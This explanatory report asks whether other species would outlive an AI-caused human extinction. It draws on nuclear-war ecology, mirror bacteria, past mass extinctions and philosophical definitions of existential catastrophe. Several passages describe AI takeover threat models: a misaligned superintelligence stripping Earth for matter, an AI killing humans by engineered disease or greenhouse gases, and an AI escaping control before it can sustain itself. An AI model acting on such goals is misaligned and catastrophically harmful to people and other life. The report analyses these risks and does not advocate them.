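# What would happen to other species if AI caused human extinction, and whether their survival would be a consolation

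## Where the question comes from and whose extinction is meant

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Since 1945 people have discussed it mainly as something humans might do to themselves, first with nuclear weapons and more recently with artificial intelligence. A common response is that cockroaches will survive us, or that nature will carry on without us. This idea appears in films, jokes and protest advertisements, and some people who repeat it seem to find it comforting.

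The remark combines two claims. The first is a prediction that other species will survive the catastrophe. The second, the *consolation claim*, is that their survival would make human extinction less bad. A person can accept either without the other. Someone might be sure that insects will survive but find no consolation in it, while someone else might think the survival of forests and whales would matter enormously but expect an AI catastrophe to destroy them too. Biology, climate science and arguments about how AI systems would behave bear on the prediction, but they cannot settle what the survivors would be worth, which is a question for moral philosophy.

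This report uses *human-only extinction* for outcomes in which humans die out and most other species survive, and *biosphere loss* for outcomes in which humans die along with nearly all other life on Earth. Many outcomes fall between these two, including the one in the most famous description of a world after nuclear war.

### The cockroach and the bomb

The cockroach story seems to begin with Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Slate's *Will Cockroaches Inherit the Earth?* (2008), citing the journalist Richard Schweid, traces it to reports that cockroaches had survived the two explosions. The University of Melbourne's *Would cockroaches really survive a nuclear apocalypse?* mentions similar rumours of insects thriving in the ruins. These accounts appear to be no more than rumours. Cockroaches tolerate far more radiation than people, but the heat and pressure of the blast would kill them, as the University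 of Florida's *Can Cockroaches Survive a Nuclear Bomb?* points out.

By 1962, H. Bentley Glass, a geneticist at Johns Hopkins University, had told the New York Times that after a nuclear war the cockroach "will take over the habitations of the foolish humans", competing only with other insects and bacteria. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, an American disarmament group, then used the idea in an advertisement, which said that the "winner of World War III will be the cockroach", not the Americans, the Russians or the Chinese.

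The remark started out as a taunt, and neither Glass nor the disarmers were offering comfort. The advertisement depends on readers finding the cockroach a contemptible successor to humanity, so using the remark as a consolation reverses what the campaigners meant.

The American journalist Jonathan Schell gave a much more careful account of what a nuclear war would leave alive. It first ran as three New Yorker articles and then became *The Fate of the Earth* (Schell, 1982), whose first part is titled "A Republic of Insects and Grass". A Christian Science Monitor columnist, who counted 187 pages in the three articles, welcomed a respectable writer's willingness to discuss the matter in detail (*Thinking about the unthinkable, 1982*, 1982).

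Schell began by complaining that American and Soviet leaders had spoken of the ruin of the warring nations, the end of civilisation, the extinction of mankind and the extinction of all life as if these were interchangeable. He distinguished them because they differ in likelihood and presumably call for different political responses. The death of humanity would be the end of the world in a strict sense, but the death of all life would be "not merely a human but a planetary end".

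The title comes from a calculation about an imagined Soviet attack on the United States. Schell supposed that ten thousand megatons of bombs were exploded on the ground to produce the most fallout. The average radiation dose across the country in the first week would exceed ten thousand rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). American government agencies had spent years irradiating plants and animals to find out what doses killed them, so Schell could compare the dose from the attack with the dose each kind of organism could survive.

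| Organism | Lethal dose of gamma radiation, in rads |
|---|---|
| Cattle at pasture | 180 |
| Sheep at pasture | 240 |
| Horses at pasture | 350 |
| Pigs at pasture | 550 |
| Poultry at pasture | 800 |
| Fish | 1,100 to about 5,600 |
| Most crops | below 5,000 |
| Most deciduous trees | about 2,000 to 10,000 |
| Grasses | 6,000 to 33,000 |
| Insects, in most known cases | about 2,000 to 100,000 |

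Nearly all the mammals and birds would die. So would the pines, which are about as sensitive to radiation as mammals, and then most of the broad-leaved trees. The dead forests would then burn. The effect on fish was harder to predict, because water shields them but fallout also washes into it. Much of the grass would survive. Many plant-eating insects tolerate high doses of radiation, and they would multiply with the birds gone. This led to the conclusion that "at the outset" the country would be a republic of insects and grass.

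People who borrow the phrase tend to drop its limits. Schell applied it to one country, under something close to the heaviest attack then possible, and only to the first period afterwards. Schell called the later pattern of life imponderable. A 1975 report by the US National Academy of Sciences had estimated that a war on this scale would destroy 30 to 70 per cent of the ozone layer over the Northern Hemisphere and 20 to 40 per cent over the Southern. Scientists told Schell that the extra ultraviolet light could blind animals worldwide, including the insects that many plants need for pollination. (Schell was writing just before researchers proposed the theory of nuclear winter, which greatly changed the expected effects on climate.) Still, Schell found nothing in the geological record to suggest that a sudden shock could end all life. Life as a whole recovers given hundreds of millions of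 years, though any particular set of species may vanish. Schell also argued that a full-scale war *could* cause human extinction, but that nobody could say it would.

The republic of insects and grass also shows how misleading the phrase "most other species survive" can be. Insects make up more than half of all described animal species. A catastrophe that spared most of them could therefore count as human-only extinction by number of species, even if it killed almost every animal a child can name. People who take comfort in nature's survival probably don't have that outcome in mind.

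Schell also came close to denying that questions of value can arise once humans are gone. When we call something useful, just or beautiful, we assume people for whom it is so. Schell concluded that humanity is the source of every form of worth we know and so cannot be weighed against other things of worth. After our extinction the physical world would go on, but "without the beholder the beauty goes to waste". Schell anticipated the reply that some god or alien might look on and judge the loss, and called it an evasion, since whoever imagines such an onlooker has "covertly manufactured a survivor". The same objection could apply to anyone who takes comfort in picturing a quiet green Earth after us, since they are still imagining it as someone would see it.

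This is a strong position, and Schell did not hold it entirely consistently. Schell allowed that the worth of things might in some sense remain in them for any later creatures able to appreciate it, and declined to say whether beauty lies in the observer or the object. The argument also fits beauty, which may need an admirer, better than it fits pain, since a burned deer suffers whether or not any human knows of it. Schell noted in passing that animals share many of our needs and desires, but did not pursue the point.

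Something like the consolation claim had already appeared among the planners of the time. Schell quotes a civil defence official who suggested that a nuclear war "could alleviate some of the factors leading to today's ecological disturbances". The official granted that this was verging on the macabre, and Schell thought it was well past that point. The official was talking about fewer people and less industry, not extinction, but similarly counted a disaster for humans as partly a gain for nature.

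### From nuclear war to AI

Around the turn of the century, researchers in a new field took up the vocabulary of the nuclear debate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its central term, "existential risk". In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) listed ways in which intelligent life on Earth might suddenly end, roughly in order of probability. He ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, just ahead of an engineered virus. By this he meant a machine with an enormous intellectual advantage over us and a mistaken goal.

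These disasters would have very different effects on other species. An engineered virus might kill people and little else. In Bostrom's nanotechnology scenario, microscopic self-copying robots could eat up the biosphere. In his superintelligence example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, leaving no Earth for any species to live on. Bostrom puts them all on one list because he was sorting dangers by what they would do to intelligent life rather than by what else would die.

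When public warnings about AI mention extinction, they mostly mean human extinction. The best-known warning is a single sentence, signed by hundreds of AI researchers and quoted in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), which calls for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't specify whose extinction, but readers naturally assume it means ours, partly because a human pandemic leaves other species largely alone. The article, by a scientist at the RAND Corporation, considers only whether an AI could kill every person. It concludes that an AI probably could not do so with nuclear weapons, because it expects some people would survive even if all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads were fired.

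The arguments of September 2026 followed the same pattern. When Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, backed it, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* described how it might happen, through biological and chemical weapons, attacks on infrastructure, or systems that escape human control. It also warned that people use "doom" for anything from literal extinction to the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control, much the same confusion that Schell had found among statesmen. The coverage leaves out other species, which is understandable in a warning addressed to people, but readers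 cannot tell from it whether any of them are expected to survive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, made the unusually explicit prediction in TIME in March 2023 that if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, "every single member of the human species and all biological life on Earth" will die shortly afterwards. He was describing a *misaligned superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than humans whose goals are not the ones its makers intended. Yudkowsky thinks such a system would care neither for us nor for sentient life in general, and would have other uses for our atoms and theirs. He asserts this more than he argues for it, and most of the article's emotional weight rests on human children. But if the mechanism is right, the old joke about cockroaches outliving us loses its basis. Cockroaches can survive far more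 radiation than cows can, but that would not protect them from a machine collecting raw material.

### Whom the definitions count

Researchers in this field speak less often of extinction than of *existential catastrophe*, an event that destroys the long-term potential of humanity or, on some definitions, of intelligent life from Earth. An *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes, could qualify even if it killed no one. The definitions differ over whose potential counts. Suppose, for example, that an AI catastrophe has killed all humans and all other animals except insects, and that the AI itself has stopped working.

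In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world left to insects would plainly qualify. If humans lived on while much of the rest of nature disappeared, Bostrom would class the event as "endurable", along with threats to biodiversity, moderate global warming and economic recessions, because humanity could recover or find ways to cope. He added that an endurable risk may still be very serious. In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object that a bar this high relegates mass suffering on a planetary scale to a lesser class. Their objection is about human history, but Bostrom's definition puts the loss of other species in the same class.

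In a later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) explains that "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. This excludes other animals alive today, including chimpanzees and whales. The wording is broad in order to include our descendants, whatever they become, because what we value isn't tied to our biological species. Bostrom also stipulates that human extinction before technological maturity counts as an existential catastrophe even if another intelligent species might one day evolve, partly because that species might lack the qualities we care about.

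In the 2013 paper, Bostrom also estimates the size of the loss. If a billion people could live on Earth at a time, and Earth stays habitable for another billion years, that makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. This is the lowest of his estimates, since it leaves out space travel and minds running on computers. In our test world all of those lives are lost, and the insects' survival doesn't offset any of the loss, because the calculation covers only the lives of persons.

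In a note to the paper, Bostrom suggests that we may have responsibilities to animals, and that a technologically mature civilisation that failed to help animals suffering in the wild might count as flawed. He also considers someone who is unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake but sure that losing it would not be good. Such a person has a reason to prevent the loss. By the same reasoning, they should prefer human-only extinction to biosphere loss, other things being equal. But this assumes that the loss would not be good, which people who believe that most wild animals lead miserable lives do not accept.

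Bostrom also says that an existential catastrophe is not bad by definition, and that certain extinctions might be relatively benign under some theories of value. This bears directly on the consolation claim, because a person can accept his definition, agree that the insect world falls under it, and still argue about how bad that world is.

A superintelligence built on Earth would seem to count as "Earth-originating intelligent life". If it killed us and carried on, intelligent life from Earth would not literally have gone extinct, so the catastrophe would have to qualify under the second half of the definition, as a ruined future. Bostrom describes such a case, in which unconscious machines replace biological minds, leaving a wealthy future with no conscious beings in it. The philosopher Émile Torres observed in 2015, however, in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (published by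 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), that the term more often refers to our own species, as in the definition given by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Under that definition, any outcome that kills all humans qualifies, whatever else is left.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He denies that only humans count, though his wording sounds narrower than Bostrom's. He uses "humanity" to include any new moral agents we give rise to, and its potential includes what it could do for other creatures. He gives humans a special place because, as far as we know, no other beings can respond to moral reasons and choose what is best. The insect world has lost this capacity, so Ord would count it as an existential catastrophe. Part of the loss would fall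 on the animals, who would lose the only species that might have set out to help them. Someone who thinks humans mostly harm other animals will want to know why we should expect the help to outweigh the harm.

Hilary Greaves, also at Oxford, compares several definitions in *Concepts of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). Greaves rejects "the extinction of the human species" because our species must end some day in any case, so only a premature end can be the catastrophe, and because replacement by a successor species with the same morally important features would be no great loss. Greaves thinks humans are special for their intelligence and their especially high degree of *sentience*, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Greaves prefers to call an event an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys much of humanity's expected value, where "humanity" is short for intelligent,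 sentient life that began on Earth. Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability.

The word "permanent" matters in the test case. If the insects' descendants were likely to produce another intelligent and sentient species in good time, the loss might be temporary and the event not existential. If that were unlikely, the event would be existential. In both cases, the insects matter for what might come after them. Greaves says that human extinction would plausibly be a massive catastrophe by impartial standards even if other species survived. But the argument from sentience compares one individual with another, and there are vastly more insects than people. If an insect feels even a little, comparing totals could give a different result.

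For insects to count in their own right, the definition would have to drop the requirement of intelligence and include every sentient being. This amendment would change the results more than any other. Human-only extinction would then be a much smaller event than biosphere loss, at least in the number of deaths, and the destruction of all other animals could be an existential catastrophe even if humanity were unharmed. The verdict on the world of insects would still depend on whether insects are sentient and, if they are, on whether their lives contain more good than bad.

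### How far the destruction reaches

Most of these definitions only separate existential catastrophes from everything else. A proposal from 2021 also divides existential catastrophes by how far they reach. Some would kill all humans but leave at least some other life on Earth. Others would kill all life on Earth but go no further. The rest would spread through space and destroy the prospects of life elsewhere too, as a self-copying technology or an expanding AI might.

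The proposal gives rough numbers for the three. Suppose the universe stays usable for 100 billion years and a civilisation descended from us would produce one unit of value a year, or 100 billion units in all. If only humans die, another species on Earth might reach our level in half a billion years and do 0.7 times as well, producing about 70 billion units. If all life on Earth dies, aliens might turn up after 50 billion years and do 0.2 times as well, producing 10 billion. The losses are roughly 30, 90 and 100 billion units. (The original prints 95 for the middle figure, but its inputs give 90.) On these guesses, the death of all life on Earth is about three times as bad as the death of humans alone.

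The numbers are too uncertain to rely on. The proposal describes several of them as wild guesses, and the result depends heavily on how likely *re-evolution* is, meaning the evolution of another species able to build a technological civilisation. The division by reach is useful even without the numbers, because it shows that "extinction from AI" could refer to outcomes of very different size. But the proposal values surviving animals only as possible ancestors of a civilisation-building species, so a cockroach whose line never leads to one adds nothing to the total. It also leaves aside the in-between cases, such as Schell's, in which complex life dies and simpler life survives.

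The factual disagreement is about whether other species would survive. Some disasters, such as an engineered pandemic, could in principle kill every human and leave most other species alive. Cockroaches are less certain to survive than people joke, since many of them live off us. Yudkowsky and others expect a misaligned superintelligence to destroy the rest of life as a side effect of taking the planet's matter and energy. Some think an AI might instead leave other species alone, or even protect them, because doing so would take few of its resources. Evolutionary biologists are divided on whether any surviving species could ever build a civilisation.

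Some environmental philosophers believe that nature has *intrinsic value*, meaning value in itself, apart from its use to anyone, so its survival would matter a great deal. Others reply that most of what makes human extinction terrible is the loss of people and everything they might have done, and that the survival of other species cannot make up for it. Some people who worry about *wild animal suffering*, the harm that animals undergo in nature from hunger, disease, predation, parasites and early death, suspect that the survival of other species would make the outcome worse.

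## Disasters that would end humanity and leave most other species

The belief that nature would carry on is easiest to defend for disasters that leave nothing in control of the planet. Other species would then have to survive a single catastrophe, as life has done many times, but nothing would take over the land for its own uses afterward. *Human extinction’s impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the most likely disasters of this kind: pandemics (which an AI might engineer), nuclear war, a collapse from lack of energy, and an AI that kills or disempowers people but fails to sustain itself.

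### A disease that infects only people

Most germs can infect only a few kinds of animal. A germ has to enter the body, feed there and evade the immune system, and the adaptations that let it do so in one species often fail in another. A disease could therefore, in principle, kill every human and leave whales, oaks and beetles unharmed. Chimpanzees and gorillas would be most at risk, because they catch many human infections. A germ that came to humans from animals might also spread back to them.

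Killing everyone is much harder than killing nearly everyone. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who doubted in Scientific American that nuclear weapons could kill everyone, calculated with two colleagues that a pandemic that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team still judged a pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, so something else, not necessarily a disease, would have to reach them. Attacks on these communities, on scattered islands and in mountain valleys, would probably do little harm to most other species.

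If people died out in this way, most of the animals that died as a result would be those in human care, and they would die of neglect rather than infection.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are a biological risk that does not fit this pattern. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Evolution could not produce one because it would have to reverse everything at once. Nobody has made one either, but some researchers had begun early work toward it when 38 scientists, including some who had long hoped to create such a bacterium, published a warning.

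*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) sets out the scientists' concern that mirror bacteria could evade immune systems. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and reversed molecules would have the wrong shapes. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut up, which is how the immune system normally identifies an intruder, and they don't reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria slip through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs all the time, and a healthy body clears them. If the body could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply inside it without any special adaptation to that host. The need for such adaptation protects other species from most human diseases, but it would then not protect them from mirror bacteria.

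Outside the body, mirror bacteria would be immune to the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to eat them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans. People might protect themselves and some crops for a while, but they could not treat whole forests. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) also says that developing and deploying protection for every affected species would probably be impossible.

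The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) describes a September 2025 workshop where participants disagreed about whether mirror cells could survive in nature. The cells would have to compete with ordinary microbes for nutrients, and much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. Several participants thought there was too little evidence to judge the threat. In 2024, Adamala and colleagues estimated that the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away.

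Even the worst case would not end all life, because most microbes have no tissues to infect. It could still destroy most of what people picture when they say that nature will survive, since a weapon aimed at humans would work by a mechanism that affects frogs and wheat plants in almost the same way.

### An AI that cannot keep its machines running

Yudkowsky has described an AI attack in which everybody on Earth suddenly falls over dead. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI) points out that the attacker might not survive, because AI systems need electricity and people run the power plants. The essay adds that AI systems also depend on computer chips, whose supply chain has many steps in different parts of the world, each with only a few key firms. Much of the necessary knowledge is held only by engineers who learned it on the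 job, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

On this argument, the grid would probably fail within days or weeks of our deaths, and the computers would stop with it. Some solar panels and batteries might last longer, but the machines would wear out within a few years with nobody to repair them. Other species would be harmed only by whatever the AI had done to kill us.

This scenario is possible only until AI can sustain itself without humans, and nobody knows when that will be. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI risk, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems with enough mines, factories, chip plants and robots to maintain themselves and grow without human labour. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra asks whether AI systems would keep going if a plague killed all humans one day. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) argues that a population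 of AIs that could do so is plausible within five to ten years.

An AI clever enough to kill everyone would presumably also see that it needed people to run the power plants. It could wait until it had robots to do this, or keep some people alive to work for it. An AI that killed everyone and then shut down for lack of power would have to have misjudged its abilities, or pursued a goal that didn't require it to survive. Neither is absurd, but requiring one of them makes the scenario less likely.

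Vermeer's team listed the ability to keep operating without people as one of four things an AI would need in order to cause human extinction. Once society began to collapse, someone or something would have to go after the survivors, and an AI that lost its power supply in the second week could not do that. So the scenario requires an AI that can't maintain its power supply but can kill eight billion people, including those on remote islands, before the power fails. That seems possible mainly with a very fast and thorough weapon, and the fate of other species would then depend on which weapon it was.

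### Nuclear winter

Schell's calculation covered one heavily bombed country and left out nuclear winter, which would spread the harm to places that were not bombed. Smoke from burning cities, factories and oilfields would rise into the upper atmosphere, where rain cannot wash it out, and block sunlight for years.

Modellers disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would send into the atmosphere. Xia and colleagues estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, mostly through famine, while Reisner and colleagues expect less soot to form and spread, with milder effects. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, covers both findings and concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction directly.

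The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) collects simulations of wars that send between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The estimated cooling ranges from 1 to 15°C and is greatest about three years after the war. In the largest case, the light available for photosynthesis falls by about 60 per cent in the first year and takes around ten years to return to normal. For comparison, the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 reduced sunlight by 2.5 per cent and cooled the world by half a degree. About eight years after the largest war, when the soot has cleared but the ozone layer has not yet recovered, ultraviolet light at the surface rises by 10 to 20 per cent for about four years.

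A brief spell of extreme cold kills fewer species than one might expect. Plants can regrow from seeds and buried roots, and many animals have eggs or larvae that outlast the adults. Early this century, a week of extreme cold in New Mexico, when temperatures fell to minus 31°C, did not change the make-up of the plant community. But a nuclear winter would last for years, and nobody knows how long seeds and roots could survive.

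The damage would also be uneven. Northern forests would lose part of their growing season. In grasslands and deserts, where plants mostly lack water, growth might increase because cooler air dries the soil more slowly. Rivers and lakes would fill with ash and eroded soil, though species in deep lakes might avoid the worst effects. Marine food chains depend on floating algae that need light, and in one simulation of the largest war, algae growth in the eastern equatorial Pacific falls by about half. Large animals that must eat every day would probably suffer most, along with tropical species that have never experienced frost.

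The National Academies call the effects on biodiversity "highly uncertain". They found only one study of the effects on ocean biodiversity, and it used a fairly simple model of algae. Researchers also built most of these models to study slow warming, which gives species some time to adapt or move. One harm the Academies discuss, survivors clearing tropical forests to replace farmland lost in the north, would not happen if humans went extinct.

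*Extinction magnitude of animals in the near future* (Kaiho, 2022) estimates the share of animal species that could go extinct. Kunio Kaiho, an earth scientist at Tohoku University in Japan, compared the share of species lost in earlier mass extinctions with the size of four changes that accompanied them: abnormal temperatures, pollution, loss of forest, and soot in the stratosphere. Kaiho then applied those relationships to the coming centuries. The table gives the combined results for marine animals and for land vertebrates (amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals). The first three rows assume that humans bring emissions, pollution and deforestation under control later this century.

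| Event | Sea animal species lost | Four-limbed land species lost |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war | 3–13% | 15–21% |
| Smaller war, such as India and Pakistan | 8–15% | 22–28% |
| Major war, such as the United States and Russia | 26–28% | 29–36% |
| Major war plus the worst warming, pollution and forest loss | 34–55% | 46–54% |
| End-Permian extinction, for comparison | 80% | 97% |

Kaiho defines a "major mass extinction" as a loss of more than 60 per cent of species, so even the worst of these wars would not cause one. On these figures, most other species would survive a nuclear war, except towards the upper end of the worst case, where slightly more than half would die out.

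The estimates are rough. Kaiho estimates that soot alone would eliminate 40 to 50 per cent of species in a major war, but the combined figure for all four causes is lower, apparently because the method takes something like a weighted average of them instead of adding them up. The relationship between soot and extinction is based largely on one event, the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. The table also leaves out insects, which make up most animal species.

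It is also unclear how well the table fits a world without humans. The figures are too high in that they include losses from farming, pollution and emissions over the coming century, most of which would stop if everyone died. But they are probably too low for a war that caused extinction by itself, because they describe wars that billions of people would probably survive. A winter harsh enough to starve the last few thousand humans, who would have stored food, tools and fishing boats, would probably be worse for deer and bears than anything Kaiho considered. The estimates fit best if the war kills only some people and something else, such as disease, kills the rest.

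### What past extinctions left alive

The end-Permian extinction, about 252 million years ago, is the worst in the fossil record. According to Kaiho, it eliminated 80 per cent of animal species in the sea and 97 per cent of those on land, along with essentially all the forests. The end-Cretaceous extinction, about 66 million years ago, followed the impact of a large asteroid. It eliminated an estimated 70 to 75 per cent of species.

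*The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events* (Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb, 2017) notes that hardly any land animals heavier than 25 kilograms survived the end-Cretaceous extinction, and that the few that did were cold-blooded. About 90 per cent of bony fish species survived, and the deep sea was largely unaffected. This pattern makes sense if the main cause of death was a long period of cold and darkness. Small animals need less food than large ones, and cold-blooded animals need less than warm-blooded ones of the same weight. Water cools slowly, and whole communities around volcanic vents on the ocean floor live on chemical energy and hardly depend on sunlight.

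Adult humans, like gorillas, wolves, deer and elephants, are warm-blooded land animals that weigh more than 25 kilograms. A disaster that killed us through cold and hunger would do the most harm to animals like these, which are the species people find easiest to care about. A disease that killed us could leave all of them alive.

Kaiho has also looked for a general link between temperature and extinction. According to TweakTown's *Earth's next mass extinction now has a new timeline*, the largest extinctions coincided with about 7°C of cooling or 9°C of warming. The coldest nuclear winters in the simulations involve well over 7°C of cooling. This might mean a worse outcome than the table suggests, but the two figures may not be comparable, because the cold would last a few years and temperatures estimated from ancient rocks often average over much longer periods.

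Vermeer's team found one other way that an AI might kill everyone. It could release greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide until nowhere on Earth was cool enough for people. That would presumably be too hot for most other large mammals as well. One precedent is mildly reassuring, because the world warmed by about 6.5°C some 56 million years ago without a mass extinction. Kaiho points out that the forests survived that warming and no soot or haze blocked the sun. The warming in the team's scenario would be faster, and the planet would probably get hotter.

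Life does recover. Erin Saupe, a palaeobiologist at Oxford, says in The Week's *What would happen to Earth if humans went extinct?* that biodiversity often returns within roughly two to five million years of a major mass extinction, and takes longer after the most severe ones. That is a short time for a planet that may stay habitable for animals for hundreds of millions of years more. But "recovery" refers to the number and variety of species. The lost species don't come back. Mammals diversified after the end-Cretaceous extinction because so many of the animals that had occupied the land were gone, and whatever followed the next one would be just as new. (Whether it might include another species able to build a civilisation is a separate question.)

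### The first decades without people

Suppose a disease killed every human and did no direct harm to other species. The first animals to die would probably be those kept indoors. Chickens and pigs on factory farms depend on pumps for water and fans for air, and most could not get out. Pets locked in houses would live only slightly longer.

Animals that escaped would face predators, and Carlton Basmajian of Iowa State University, quoted in The Week, expects farm animals to be easy prey for bears, coyotes, wolves and panthers. Cats would go wild, though larger animals would eat many of them, and most dogs would die. Alan Weisman's 2007 book *The World Without Us* is the best-known attempt to trace this process. *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* draws on it for the prediction that predators would kill most domestic animals, while dogs and horses might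 become more like their wild ancestors.

These predictions are compatible, because most dogs could die within a year or two while a few packs survived and bred. Horses, pigs, goats and cats have all established wild populations in places where people released them, so their descendants have a good chance of surviving in at least some regions. Breeds developed for extreme production have a much smaller chance. A chicken bred to gain weight as fast as possible is poorly equipped for life in the wild, even without predators.

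Rats and pigeons in cities feed largely on what people store or throw away. They might thrive on abandoned food for some months, but then their numbers would fall sharply. Many cockroaches in cold climates would also struggle because they depend on heated buildings. Other species would move into the empty buildings. Termites and creepers would break up wooden houses first, and weather would bring down concrete later. Basmajian thinks that today's world would still be vaguely recognisable after a thousand years.

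Many wild species would benefit because hunting, fishing, ploughing and logging would stop at once. Plastic and other waste would keep trapping and poisoning animals for a very long time, and unattended reactors and chemical plants would contaminate the land around them. Still, writers who have imagined a world without humans tend to expect many more large animals than there are now.

Human extinction would not necessarily increase the total number of animals. The same post cites a very cautious estimate by Brian Tomasik, a writer on animal suffering, that humanity has reduced the number of wild animals by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. Most animals are tiny, and nobody has good figures on whether humans have made mites or small crustaceans more or less common. Fishing may even have increased the number of fish in the sea, since removing large predatory fish lets smaller ones multiply.

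Places that people have already left provide some evidence of how other species would fare without us. After the reactor accident at Chernobyl in 1986, the Soviet authorities moved more than 100,000 people out of the surrounding land. Deryabina and colleagues reported in 2015 that elk, deer and wild boar had become about as common there as in uncontaminated nature reserves nearby, and that wolves were far more common. Large mammals seem to have gained more from people leaving than they lost from the radiation.

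Chernobyl is only partial evidence that other species would survive a disaster that ended humanity. Wolves and elk could move in from the surrounding land, which they couldn't do if the disaster were global. People built a shelter over the ruined reactor, and some still work in the zone and fight fires there. Animal counts are also a poor measure of health, since a population can hold steady while many of its members sicken and die young. And Chernobyl had radiation but no darkness or cold, so it is much more like the aftermath of a pandemic than that of a nuclear war.

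### What it would take to kill everything

The fossil record is biased towards making life look very hard to kill, because if an earlier catastrophe had sterilised the Earth, nobody would be here to study the rocks. Sloan and colleagues avoid this bias by using physics to estimate how much energy it would take to wipe out one of the hardiest kinds of animal known.

Tardigrades are eight-legged animals, usually less than a millimetre long. They can survive for a few minutes at minus 272°C or 150°C, and for decades at minus 20°C. They tolerate the vacuum of space and 1,200 times atmospheric pressure. They also survive radiation doses of 500,000 rads or more, while the limit for the toughest insects is about 100,000 by Schell's figures.

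Radiation is an inefficient way to kill all tardigrades because water absorbs it. Any burst strong enough to kill those on the ocean floor would boil the sea above them first. The oceans hold about 1.35 × 10²¹ kilograms of water, and warming each kilogram by 1°C takes 4,184 joules. Warming all of it therefore takes 5.6 × 10²⁴ joules per degree, or 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules for the rise of roughly 100°C needed to bring the oceans to a boil.

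This is about as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in a century, and roughly 13 million times the energy of the ten-thousand-megaton attack that Schell imagined. All the heat from that attack, spread evenly through the sea, would warm the water by less than a hundred-thousandth of a degree.

Few natural events could boil the oceans. An asteroid would need a mass of at least 1.7 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, and astronomers know of only 19 that large, apart from a few dwarf planets. An exploding star would have to be about thirty times closer than the nearest star other than the Sun. Sloan and colleagues put the chance of such an asteroid impact at no more than about one in 100,000 per billion years. They think their figures, if anything, overstate the danger, because much of an asteroid's energy would not heat the sea.

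Killing off tardigrades might take less energy than boiling the oceans directly, for two reasons. Tardigrades that can survive a few minutes of heat may not be able to live in it, and they still have to eat, so a real population would probably die out well before the oceans boiled, though some microbes would last longer. A smaller event might also start a runaway greenhouse effect, in which water vapour traps heat and the heat evaporates more water. Sloan and colleagues reckon that this could lower the energy needed by a factor of about a hundred, but it would still be more than 100,000 times the energy of Schell's war.

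The claim that life will survive us is therefore very well supported if it means life of any kind and the disaster is a single event. The calculation is much weaker evidence that forests, birds and mammals would survive, because they would disappear long before the last tardigrade. It also doesn't rule out sterilisation by something that stayed on Earth and kept adding heat year after year.

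## What cockroaches can and cannot survive

The proverb is usually about radiation, and published estimates of how much radiation cockroaches can survive vary widely. Pest Control Technology quotes George Beccaloni, an insect curator at London's Natural History Museum, as saying that cockroaches are only about five times as resistant as humans. Indiana Public Media's *Cockroaches V. Radiation* (2019) gives a figure of more than 150 times. Much of the gap seems to come from differences in how old the cockroaches were and how long the experimenters waited before counting the dead.

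### Lethal doses

Scientists now measure absorbed radiation in grays, but this section gives doses in rads so that they can be compared with Schell's figures. One gray is 100 rads. A dose of about 450 rads kills roughly half the people who receive it.

The best-known test on cockroaches was done for the television show MythBusters. The Hindu's *Myth of cockroachs immunity to nuclear irradiation busted* (2008) describes how the team, with help from a US government laboratory, exposed groups of 50 German cockroaches to 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rads of gamma rays. It gave flour beetles and fruit flies the same doses. A month later, according to Mental Floss, about half the cockroaches in the lowest-dose group were alive, as were 10 per cent of those given 10,000 rads. Some of the deaths at the lowest dose may have been unrelated to radiation, since these insects live for less than a year. At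 100,000 rads, every cockroach was dead by the second day, when 90 per cent of the flour beetles and 40 per cent of the fruit flies were still alive.

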